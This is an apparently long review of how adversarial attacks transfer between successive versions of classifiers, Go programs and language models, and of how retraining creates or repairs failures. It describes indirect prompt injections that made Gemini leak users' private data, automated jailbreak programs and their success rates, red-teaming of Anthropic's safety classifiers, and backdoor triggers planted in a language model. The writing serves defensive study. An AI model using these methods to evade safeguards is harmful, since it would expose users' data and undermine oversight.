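Ordinary forward transfer uses attacks made for one earlier version at a time. An attacker who has several earlier versions can attack them all together, which makes a harder test. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) measured how much harder the test becomes.

They imagine a company that needs to replace a leaked classifier with one that resists attacks made for the leaked copy. They train each version from scratch rather than repairing the previous one. Every version uses the same photographs plus its own set of artificial images, which push the versions to differ. From 50 such models, they choose a series of eight, each time adding the one that best resists attacks built from those already chosen.

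Among these eight versions, an attack made for one version worked on another 19% of the time on average. Attacks built from all earlier versions did much better as the series went on.

| Version attacked | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks built from all earlier versions | 7% | 26% | 35% | 51% | 61% | 71% | 75% |

No version had adversarial training, and Ding and colleagues easily made 1,000 successful attacks for each source. The versions still had a great many failures in common, but attacks made for a single version mostly did not expose them. A tester who saw only the 19% might have wrongly concluded that each version had repaired four-fifths of the others' failures.

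The first-order formula suggests why. Suppose all the versions have gradients of the same length, each made up of a part that every version shares and a part of its own, and that these private parts are at right angles to one another. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between any two versions' gradients. An attacker who averages the gradients of k versions keeps the shared part, while the private parts shrink. The cosine between the average and a new version's gradient is then

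$$\cos\theta_k = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}}$$

With ρ = 0.2, using one earlier version gives a cosine of 0.20, and using seven gives 0.36. For the same ε, the loss on the new version therefore rises almost 1.8 times as much with seven earlier versions as with one.

Ding and colleagues define compound transferability, in theory, as the share of all earlier versions' failures that the new version also has:

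$$\frac{|F_n \cap (F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_{n-1})|}{|F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_{n-1}|}$$

The attacks in their experiment do not sample those failures evenly. More than 90% of the attacks fooled every earlier version, so they came mostly from the failures that all the earlier versions shared. The experimental figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many old failures remain, but a good test of whether the most widely shared ones do. When the attacker submitted only attacks that had fooled every earlier version, the success rate against version 8 rose from 75% to 84%.

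Adding a filter that recognises attacks made from earlier versions reduced forward transfer from 75% to 22.5%. The classifier behind the filter was unchanged and kept all its failures. An adversarially trained classifier could learn to recognise these attacks internally, and its forward transfer would fall in the same way, even under the combined attack.

### Apps and text

The first-order account assumes that an attacker can change an input by small amounts. Demontis and colleagues also tested it where this is impossible, on classifiers that detect malicious Android apps. They described each app by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features but could not remove any, since that might stop the malware from working. To compare the classifiers, they set each one's threshold so that it blocked 0.5% of harmless apps.

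The main results were the same as for digits. Strongly regularised classifiers were harder to attack, and attacks crafted on them transferred better to other classifiers. Random forests resisted attacks much better than they had on digits, because adding a few features rarely affects every tree. The explanation is therefore not specific to pixels, but how well a classifier resists transferred attacks depends on what the attacker may change.

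Text fits the assumption even less well, and many programs that attack text filters work by trial and error, using only the filter's scores or answers. Such a program may find quirks that no other model shares. The rewritten attacks on PIGuard that Liu and colleagues tested seem to have relied on such quirks, since they did no better than the stock text against an agent with no filter. By contrast, attacks made for the hardened image networks of Awad and colleagues did more damage to undefended networks than ordinary attacks did. Attacking a stronger text filter therefore does not guarantee high backward transfer.

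Gradient masking is also less of a concern for the language datasets built in rounds. The crowdworkers who wrote those examples saw the model's answers and did not use its gradients, so masking could not have kept them from finding its failures.

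## New failures found by attacking the retrained model afresh

A cross-version matrix shows whether inputs that fool one version also fool another. To find inputs that only the new version gets wrong under attack, developers can attack each version separately, starting from the same inputs. Researchers who did this with image classifiers found newly vulnerable images after every update, even when the new classifier was more robust overall. Adversarially trained models also fail against kinds of attack left out of their training, but the standard model often has the same failures, in which case the training did not create them.

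### Negative flips and robustness negative flips

Yan and colleagues measure negative flips, the inputs that go from right to wrong in an update, as a share of all m test inputs:

$$\text{NF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_{\text{old}}(x_j) = y_j \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_{\text{new}}(x_j) \neq y_j\right]$$

Here x is an input, y is its true label, and ŷ is a model's predicted label. The symbol before the brackets equals 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise.

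Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, define the robustness negative flip rate in the same way for inputs under attack:

$$\text{RNF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_{\text{old}}(x'_j) = y_j \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_{\text{new}}(x''_j) \neq y_j\right]$$

In this formula, x′ is the result of searching near x for an attack on the old model, and x″ is the result of a separate search against the new model. Both searches have the same limit on how much x can be changed. An input counts as a flip only if the first search finds no attack and the second search finds one.

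Backward transfer can show a new failure where there is no robustness negative flip. Suppose version 1 of a threat filter passes "Your brakes won't be working on the drive home" but blocks "Shame if your brakes went on the way home", and version 2 does the reverse. Someone attacking version 2 finds the "Shame" wording. Version 1 blocks it, so it lowers backward transfer and counts as a new failure. But an attacker who may reword the threat can get it past either version, so this isn't a robustness negative flip, and the person receiving the threat is no worse off than under version 1.

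Retraining could therefore replace every failure with another one close by, and the robustness negative flip rate would still be zero. For the photograph classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, direct attacks succeeded against the ordinary network on 98.8% of images, so replacing it with the hardened network could produce robustness negative flips on at most 1.2%. Yet as measured by backward transfer, about half or more of the attacks found against the hardened network exploited new failures.

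The flip rate also depends on how thorough both searches are. An old failure is counted as new if the search against the old model missed it, and a new failure is not counted if the search against the new model misses it. Gradient masking in the old model would therefore raise the measured rate, and masking in the new model would lower it.

### Updates between seven robust image classifiers

Angioni and colleagues attacked seven published classifiers of small colour photographs, all designed to resist attacks. They attacked each one on the same 2,000 test images, using a 50-step gradient method that could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They ranked the models from M1, the least robust, to M7. Whenever a more robust model replaced a less robust one, about 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips.

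In the update from M3 to M5, the robust error, which is the share of images that the model gets wrong under attack, fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. But 6.30% of the images became newly attackable. If P is the share that became newly protected, then

$$40.65 = 41.55 - P + 6.30 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = 7.20$$

Of the 2,000 images, M5 protected 144 that M3 had not, and lost 126 that M3 had protected. The net gain was 18 images. The same calculation for two other updates gives these results:

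| Update | Robust error before | Robust error after | Newly attackable | Newly protected | New share of the remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 to M5 | 41.55% | 40.65% | 6.30% | 7.20% | 15% |
| M5 to M7 | 40.65% | 36.70% | 4.95% | 8.90% | 13% |
| M1 to M7 | 44.15% | 36.70% | 3.25% | 10.70% | 9% |

The last column gives the newly attackable images as a share of all images attackable on the new model. In all three updates, most of the images attackable on the new model were already attackable on the old one.

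M5's net gain of 18 images over M3 could easily be due to chance. The two models had different outcomes on 270 images, so the difference between gains and losses has a standard error of about √270, or 16 images. The improvement from M1 to M7 is much better established, because M7 gained 214 images and lost 65.

A thorough search matters at these rates. Suppose the search against M3 had missed 2% of the attackable images, or about 17. If M5 was also attackable on most of those, perhaps 14 of the 126 apparent flips would be old failures.

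We can't use these results to measure how many new failures a round of adversarial training creates, because the seven models aren't successive versions of one classifier. They have different architectures and training methods. M5, for example, comes from research on pretraining, and M7 from research on using unlabelled photographs. Comparing them is closer to replacing one supplier's filter with another's than to retraining the same one.

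Chance may also account for many of the flips. Yan and colleagues suggest dividing the negative flip rate by the rate one would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated:

$$\text{NF}_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{NF}}{(1 - E_{\text{old}})\, E_{\text{new}}}$$

where E is a model's error rate. They trained one network design twice on the same photographs and got a relative rate of 30%. Using robust errors in the same formula, the update from M3 to M5 has a relative rate of 27%, which is no higher than retraining alone produced in their experiment. The comparison is rough, since Yan and colleagues used different photographs and did not attack their networks. A better test would attack a reseeded copy of M3, but Angioni and colleagues did not report one.

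Another result from Yan and colleagues suggests that chance causes many negative flips. They replaced the old and new networks with ensembles, each averaging the outputs of many networks trained from different starting values. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 1.70%, while the error rate fell only from 30% to 26%. Averaging removes much of the random variation between training runs, so that variation probably caused most of the flips.

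### Keeping what the old model got right

Developers can try to reduce flips by penalising the new model when it departs from the old one on inputs where the old one was right. Angioni and colleagues built this into adversarial training. Their method starts from the new, more robust model and trains it further to minimise

$$\sum_i \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \Big[\gamma L(f(x'), y_i) + \alpha D(f(x'), f_{\text{new}}(x')) + \beta\, \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_{\text{old}}(x') = y_i]\, D(f(x'), f_{\text{old}}(x'))\Big]$$

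Here f is the model in training, B(x) is the set of permitted changes to x, L is the ordinary loss, and D measures the distance between two models' outputs. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1. The α term keeps f close to the new model everywhere. The β term pulls f towards the old model, but only where the old model resists the attack.

Across ten updates with high flip rates, the method reduced robustness negative flips by an average of only 0.18 percentage points compared with simply switching to the new model, or fewer than 4 images in 2,000. The rate fell from 6.30% to 6.00% in the update from M3 to M5, but it rose in three of the ten updates. Ordinary negative flips fell by an average of one percentage point, so the method improved accuracy on unaltered images more than it improved robustness.

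The same experiments show that reducing ordinary flips can greatly increase robustness flips. Angioni and colleagues applied an earlier method by Yan and colleagues, which trains only on unaltered images, to the update from M2 to M5. This reduced ordinary negative flips from 3.27% to 1.12% but raised robustness negative flips from 5.25% to 40.35%. Testing only on unaltered images would have missed the increase.

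Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied updates that add new classes. Their method tries to preserve margins, the lead of the correct class's score over the next highest score. New classes compete with the old ones and shrink these margins, so a small change in the model can turn a right answer into a wrong one. During training, the method adds a constant to the scores of the new classes. To classify an image from an old class correctly, the model then has to give that class a larger lead, which remains when the constant is removed after training. The method also trains the model to imitate the old model and a separately trained new one on the images each classifies correctly.

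When Ricci and colleagues expanded a photograph classifier from 500 classes to 1,000 without any remedy, 9.15% of test images from the original classes became negative flips. The variant of their margin-preserving method with the fewest flips reduced this to 6.02%, but raised the overall error rate from 32.88% to 34.12%. Another variant reached 6.09% with almost no loss of accuracy. The method might suit a threat filter whose developers want it to recognise fraud as well. But they did not test their models under attack, so we don't know whether it also reduces robustness negative flips.

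### Attacks limited by a different distance

Adversarial training on images usually limits how much the attacker may change each pixel. Attackers can instead make large changes to a few pixels, or rotate the image. The retrained model may well fail against these attacks, but that is a new failure only if the original model resisted them.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that training can create such failures in a simple artificial task. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1. It has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the class. Suppose the strong feature equals the class 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the class and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the accuracy of two possible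 classifiers.

| Classifier | No attack | Every feature moves by up to 0.04 | Features move by up to 2 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Moving every weak feature by 0.04 makes them all tend to indicate the wrong class, but barely changes the strong feature. Moving the strong feature by 2 reverses it, but a change of that size has almost no effect on the sum of the weak features.

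Using both kinds of feature does not solve the problem. Suppose one attacker takes an input of class +1 and changes its weak features to look like class −1. Another takes an input of class −1 and reverses its strong feature. The two altered inputs now have the same distribution, with a strong feature that usually indicates +1 and weak features that look like class −1. Their true classes differ, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Averaged over the two attacks, any classifier therefore has an error rate of at least 50%.

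A standard classifier for this task would rely mainly on the weak features and would resist attacks on the strong one. Training against small changes to every feature would create a new failure, because the classifier would come to rely on the strong feature and lose that resistance.

The experiments with real images show less damage. The next table gives accuracy under attack for standard networks and for networks trained only against small changes to every pixel. (The trained networks' figures follow from averages that Tramèr and Boneh report.)

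| Attack | Standard network | Network trained on per-pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, limit on total change | 12.4% | about 12% |
| Small colour photographs, limit on total change | 0.0% | about 19% |
| Small colour photographs, rotated and shifted | 5.9% | about 9% |

The adversarially trained networks did badly, but the standard ones did no better. Most of these failures are therefore old ones that the adversarial training did not cover. For the colour photographs, the training helped a little.

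Adding a second kind of attack to the training slightly reduced accuracy against the first. On digits, a network trained only on per-pixel changes classified 91.4% of images correctly under those attacks and almost none under rotation. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on both, it classified 85.6% correctly under rotation and 89.6% under per-pixel attacks. Its accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker chose the better of the two attacks for each image, and 62.6% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes.

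### Changes that should alter the answer

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when an input changes slightly. But sometimes a slight change alters the correct answer, and the model's answer should change too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter the true label but not the model's answer. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly insensitive model still classifies it as a 3.

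A program built most of the examples. It took an image of one digit, found a similar image of another digit, shifted and rotated the second image to line up with the first, and copied parts of the difference into the first. Forty people labelled the results, and the models were tested only on the images that people had given a new label.

With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1, the undefended model agreed with the new label on 33% of these images, while a model trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. The comparison uses a few dozen images, but every robust model tested did worse than the undefended one on every kind of altered image, so the training created failures. Models trained against larger changes did worse than those trained against smaller ones.

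Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness didn't prevent this kind of failure. One model was proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof was correct, but it assumed that an image's original label still applied after the change. When Tramèr and colleagues altered images by hand within that limit, the model agreed with people on only 12% of them.

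A text filter could develop the same fault if its developers reworded texts automatically and assumed that the labels stayed the same. "I'll fix your brakes tonight" and "I'll cut your brakes tonight" differ by one word, but only the second is a threat. Having people label each text, as Ziegler and colleagues did, avoids teaching the filter to treat the two alike. Vidgen and colleagues went further and trained their hate-speech detector on pairs of texts in which a small edit reverses the label.

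### Fog and contrast

New failures can also appear without an attacker. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that adversarial training made a classifier of small photographs more robust to random noise and many kinds of blurring, but less robust to fog and changes in contrast. Under the most severe change in contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

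The standard model did much better, so these failures are new. At least 30% of the images must be negative flips, because the fall in accuracy equals the negative flips minus the positive flips.

The paper's explanation is that noise mostly affects fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect broad patterns of light and dark. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which helps with noise but hurts with fog. Training on images with added random noise had similar effects, so the problem is not specific to training on attacks. A cross-version matrix built from small pixel attacks would not reveal it, because fog changes pixels by more than those attacks allow.

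### Sudden collapse in single-step training

Training on single-step attacks can destroy robustness that the model has already gained. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls this catastrophic overfitting and reports that accuracy under a many-step attack suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. In an experiment in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under a many-step attack collapsed around the thirteenth pass through the training data, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training jumped. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking.

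Whether these failures are new depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. A standard network has almost no robustness, and the one that Tramèr and Boneh tested on colour photographs got every image wrong under per-pixel attacks. The collapsed network is no less robust than that one, but it has lost nearly all the robustness it had shortly before the collapse. The training repaired old failures and then undid the repairs, so a developer who kept only the first and last versions would conclude that it had never worked.

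The collapse is easy to detect with a fresh attack. *Fast is better than free* recommends running a many-step attack on a small batch of training images during training, and stopping when accuracy drops. Starting each single-step attack from a random point also makes the collapse less likely. Researchers still treat the collapse as a problem to overcome, so *SORA* (2026) includes plain single-step training among its baselines.

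### Harmless messages that the new version blocks

For a text filter, negative flips include harmless messages that the old version passed and the new one blocks. Attackers who submit only threats will never find these flips, so forward and backward transfer results can look excellent while the filter becomes much less useful.

A small rise in the false-positive rate can affect many people, because most messages are harmless. Suppose a service carries a million messages, of which 1,000 are threats. Suppose also that retraining reduces the share of threats the filter misses from 20% to 10%, but raises the share of harmless messages it blocks from 1% to 1.5%. The retrained filter then stops 100 more threats and blocks about 5,000 more harmless messages.

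Two versions whose thresholds are set to block the same share of harmless messages may still block different ones. If each version blocks 200 of 10,000 harmless messages and 140 of these are the same, the new version blocks 60 that used to get through. If those 60 include a garage's reminders about brake repairs, the garage gains nothing from the 60 other messages that now get through. In the injury study, all four versions shared most of their false positives, but this may not be true of other filters.

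Few published studies measure the same filter before and after retraining. The detectors built by Dinan and colleagues and by Vidgen and colleagues both got worse on harmless text after their first round, though Vidgen and colleagues' detector recovered once its training data was better balanced. The 2026 tests in *The Autonomy Tax* and *Safety Reconstructed* suggest that current systems still react to words that attackers often use, but neither paper compares a separate filter before and after adversarial retraining.

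Developers can look for these failures by having attackers write harmless messages that a frozen version blocks, then running the cross-version test on them. The test measures forward and backward transfer of false positives separately. Low backward transfer would mean that retraining had created many of the false positives that attackers found.

### Training against failures that nobody has found

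Developers cannot write training examples of a failure that they haven't thought of. Latent adversarial training tries to get around this by altering the network's internal representation of an input. If f stands for the earlier layers of the network and g for the later ones, the method solves

$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

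The attacker adds δ after the earlier layers have processed the input, but the method is otherwise the same as ordinary adversarial training. These layers may represent differently worded threats in similar ways, so one change to the representation could stand for many changes to the text. Some changes will produce representations that no real text could produce, and training on those may be wasted effort.

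Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, compared latent with ordinary adversarial training on a photograph classifier, using 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on. They saved models at many points in training and measured the best combinations of robustness and accuracy on unattacked photographs. By this measure, latent training improved the classifier 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did.

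Most of the models produced by ordinary adversarial training in this experiment were less robust to the 18 attacks than the original network, so here too training created failures. Some of the models that Casper and colleagues trained did improve, and an earlier study had found that such training could improve robustness to the same attacks. The result evidently depends on how the training is set up.

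The gains were much smaller for text. Casper and colleagues trained the same kind of network as the Redwood injury filter on that project's ordinary texts, then tested it on the project's human-written adversarial texts. They measured how often the filter scores a randomly chosen injurious text above a randomly chosen harmless one, which reflects both missed injuries and false positives. Latent training improved the results by only about 1% more than training against attacks on the representations of individual words, and it was not better at every trade-off between performance on ordinary and adversarial texts.

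Adversarial training can also make a known failure worse. Casper and colleagues planted hidden triggers for nonsense replies in a 7-billion-parameter language model, then trained it further on harmless text without the triggers. With some settings, both latent and ordinary adversarial training made the planted behaviour harder to remove. The latent method removed the triggers better than the ordinary one on one dataset but worse on the other.

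Liu and colleagues' 2026 filter suggests the same for text, since attacks on sentence representations did no better there than paraphrases. Such attacks may save developers the work of writing and checking paraphrases, but there is little evidence so far that they repair text-filter failures that paraphrases would miss.

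## Language-model classifiers and deployed systems over many versions

Google DeepMind has tested attacks developed against one version of its Gemini model on the next version, and Anthropic has run new attacks on each of four generations of its safety classifiers. Neither company's comparison measures backward transfer, which is whether attacks on a newer version also work on an older one, so we can't tell whether the newer version's failures already existed in the older one. The most complete test over many versions comes from programs that play Go. Over nine rounds of retraining, attacks transferred between versions in only one direction, but newly trained opponents could still beat the final version.

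### Up to 60 rounds of automated attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained classifiers built from two families of language models. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the more recent Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion. The six tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review was favourable, and choosing the less harmful of two conversations.

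In each round, a program attacked the current classifier and added 200 altered texts to a pool. The team then trained the classifier on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some unaltered, and saved a copy. The smallest models went through 60 rounds and the largest through 5, so that each used a similar amount of computing. The team strengthened the attack during training because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped working.

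On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of adversarial training. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for every model size tested. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, so the classifiers had not become robust by giving the same answer to everything.

These figures come from fresh attacks on the saved versions, using texts outside the training data. They show that failures became harder to find, but not whether the remaining failures already existed in earlier versions. The pool could help answer that because it holds attacks from every round. An early version never trained on attacks from later rounds, so running those attacks on it would be a fair test of backward transfer. Testing forward transfer would require new attacks, since the later versions trained on the pool.

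Old failures could in principle have returned during the longest runs, because the training favours recent attacks that the classifier still gets wrong. By the 60th round the pool holds 12,000 texts, and the classifier rarely sees the earliest ones. But attack success kept falling, and a fresh attack would have found old failures if they had returned in large numbers.

### Attacks that the training left out

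All the attacks in this study add a short string to the text. Training against the strongest attack also protected classifiers of every size against a weaker one that uses random strings. Training small models against the weaker attack only reduced the strongest attack's success rate from above 95% to below 75%, and large models benefited even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models had learned a simple rule for detecting odd endings.

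The position of the string mattered too. During training it always came at the end. When the team moved it to nine-tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, training did not reliably protect a model of any size. (The team ran this last test with only one random seed.)

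The classifiers therefore learned, in part, where to expect an attack, much as dmz suspected of the injury filter. The failures at the start of a text are probably old ones that the training never covered, because the training gave the classifiers no obvious reason to become more sensitive there.

### Attack success and computing power

Attack success rose smoothly with the computing power that the attacker spent, both before and after adversarial training. Let ρ be the share of attacks that succeed and κ the computing spent on each. Howe and colleagues fitted their results with straight lines of the form

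$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The odds of success, ρ/(1 − ρ), therefore grow in proportion to κ^a. Suppose a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 2% of the time. Increasing κ by a factor of 100 multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the success rate to 17%.

In one example from the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time. After a small amount of adversarial training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, so its odds of success fell at least ninefold. If a were 0.5 and training left it unchanged, the failures would still be there, but an attacker would need at least 81 times as much compute to restore the old success rate.

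Attackers used compute more efficiently than defenders at every model size studied. When the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than double its previous compute. The gap was smaller for larger models, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues beyond the sizes they tested.

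Anyone comparing two versions should attack both with several budgets, because with a single small budget the success rate may be close to zero for both, even if a slightly larger budget would break one of them.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence at Go

In Go, the attacker responds to each move, so a stored attack is a player rather than a fixed input. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, misjudges large ring-shaped groups of stones. They trained an opponent that exploited this weakness to win 97% of games, though the opponent was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat.

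Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness through training. They alternated between training KataGo to resist the latest opponent and training a new opponent to beat the updated KataGo. After nine rounds they played every opponent against every version, including the originals, which gave them a complete cross-version matrix. They also varied how many search steps KataGo ran before each move, since more search makes it stronger.

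With at least 16 search steps per move, later versions usually beat the opponents from all earlier rounds. Later opponents usually beat all earlier versions. Transfer was therefore one-way across the ten versions, with no sign that old failures returned. Tseng and colleagues attribute the lasting repairs to the training data, which always included games from every earlier round.

The final version lost only a few percent of its games against the opponents it had trained on. But the ninth opponent, trained to beat it, won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps and 42% at 65,536. Two other opponents, trained without having played the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 steps but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

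All the opponents from the nine rounds exploited ring-shaped groups. The ninth beat every earlier version even at 4,096 steps, so most of the weaknesses found late had been present from the start. The opponents differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones they placed inside it. A person who knows how to counter one of these attacks can almost certainly counter them all, but KataGo had to learn the variations more or less separately.

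Two features of the experiment probably increased backward transfer. Each opponent began as a copy of the one before, so it may have kept some skill against older versions. Each opponent also queries the network it is playing against as it searches for moves, so even a stored opponent adapts to a version it has never played. One of the two new opponents won 81% of games with this search and 13% without it. This adaptation makes the high backward transfer less impressive, but it makes the low forward transfer more impressive, because old opponents failed against later versions even with this help.

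The matrix also showed that three versions were less robust than they had first looked. The fifth, sixth and eighth opponents did poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, but the ninth opponent beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training. A developer who attacked each version only once might have kept the sixth version, believing it was safer than the ninth.

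Training the nine attacking opponents took 5,114 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with 282 days for the nine defending versions of KataGo.

### A weakness that only seemed new

KataGo's developer has also used adversarial training since December 2022, starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions where earlier versions had made mistakes. Tseng and colleagues trained an opponent to beat the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from that opponent's games to the training data, and Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent to beat the May 2024 version. The table gives each opponent's win rate, with the number of KataGo's search steps in brackets.

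| KataGo version | Opponent trained to beat the December version | Opponent trained to beat the May version |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 35% (65,536) |
| May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |

The older opponent won about a twentieth as often against the May version as against its own target, the December version. The newer opponent won about five-eighths as often against the December version as against its own target, the May version. Attacks again transferred mostly in one direction, from newer opponents to older versions. The newer opponent may have won less often against the December version because the May version had new weaknesses, or only because the opponent's tactics suited the May version better.

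A third opponent exploited a different kind of mistake, in which the December version gave away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games against that version at 512 steps but did much worse against older versions. KataGo's developer examined the older versions and found that they misjudged the same positions, but the opponent had learned to reach those positions only against the version it had trained on. In a cross-version matrix, this older weakness would look like a new failure.

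An attack can therefore fail to transfer even when the older version has the same weakness. If an attack takes several steps, testers should also give the older version the final position directly. For a chat filter, this would mean showing the older version the whole conversation that fooled the newer one.

The developer added these positions to the training data as well, and the third opponent then won none of 200 games against the May version. By the rule of three, its true win rate is probably below 1.5%. Known weaknesses were easy to repair throughout the study, but this repair did not stop the next opponent from winning.

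### Stored and fresh attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist instructions that attackers hide in e-mails and other material the model reads. The training changed the model itself and did not involve a separate filter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of tests in which an attack succeeded if it made the model send a user's private information to the attacker.

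For the forward half of the cross-version test, the team first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks it had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The prompts succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Some of the prompts that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 may have been among the 8% that failed against Gemini 2.0, so forward transfer, the share of prompts successful against Gemini 2.0 that also succeeded against Gemini 2.5, is between 11% and 20%.

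The team then reran three attack programs from scratch. The next table shows how often each one stole a passport number when the model was reading an e-mail or a calendar entry.

| Attack program | E-mail, Gemini 2.0 | E-mail, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

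Shi and colleagues report that attack success fell by about 47% on average, which their table shows to be a fall of 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. But attackers can choose the program that works best. On the calendar task, which used a tool left out of the adversarial training, the best program still succeeded 94.6% of the time. It also needed fewer queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.5 (2,160) than on Gemini 2.0 (4,320).

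Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the replayed prompts alone would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness. The stored prompts covered more tools and more kinds of private information than the fresh attacks in the table, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 18% and 94.6%.

The programs built separate attacks for each model, so the fresh attacks on Gemini 2.0 do not measure backward transfer. Measuring it would require running the attacks built for Gemini 2.5 on Gemini 2.0. This should take little extra work, since DeepMind's testing system already runs attacks against past versions as well as current ones. The fresh attacks do limit the possible number of robustness negative flips. On the calendar task, the best program beat Gemini 2.0 on every test prompt, so Gemini 2.5 could not have lost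 protection on any of them. On the e-mail task, it could have lost protection on at most 0.2% of prompts.

The two models also differ in more than adversarial training. DeepMind has attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and has sometimes found that a version better at following instructions is easier to attack. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably offset some of the benefit of its adversarial training. If so, the comparison understates that benefit.

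Shi and colleagues tested eight additional defences on Gemini 2.0, using three attack programs against each. In 8 of the 24 cases, stored attacks built for the undefended model did better than fresh attacks built for the defended one. They suspect an effect like gradient masking. It is safer to run both kinds of attack and judge the defence by whichever does better.

### Test sets built from old failures

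A test set made of inputs that an earlier version got wrong makes later versions look better than they are. The earlier version scores badly because the testers chose its failures. A later version may get some of these inputs right by chance, and the set leaves out inputs that only the later version gets wrong.

We can estimate the size of this bias for two equally good models. Let E be the error rate of each, and d the share of inputs that exactly one of them gets wrong. If testers collect all the first model's errors, the second model's error rate on that set is

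$$\frac{E - d/2}{E} = 1 - \frac{d}{2E}$$

For Yan and colleagues' two copies of one image network, E was 21.7% and d was 10.4%. On a set made from the first copy's errors, the second would have an error rate of about 76%, so it would seem to have repaired 24% of the failures even though it was no better. The same would happen with the copies swapped.

The bias is smaller when the set combines failures from several versions. Suppose versions 1, 2 and 3 each supply a third of the set, and the failures of any two versions overlap as much as those of the two copies do. Each of the three would get about 84% of the set wrong, and an equally good version 4 would get 76% wrong, so a chart of the four scores would show a sudden improvement at version 4. Adding an equal share of version 4's failures would bring all four to 82%.

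DeepMind states that it optimised the attacks in its 1,799 prompts against Gemini 2.0. Chance differences of the size Yan and colleagues found could not explain a fall from 92% to 18%. But the bias may be larger here, because an attack optimised against one model can exploit quirks that even a retrained copy of that model would not share.

### Anthropic's safety classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that check users' requests to Anthropic's Claude models and the models' replies, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers learn from synthetic conversations, some of which include known kinds of attack, so their training is partly adversarial.

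Anthropic tested two versions of its classifiers in different ways. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none of them got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. A later version refused far fewer requests than the prototype. Sharma and colleagues report that in an automated test, a model with these later classifiers refused over 95% of held-out attacks, while the same model without them refused 14%. We can't tell from either result how well attacks on one version would work against the other.

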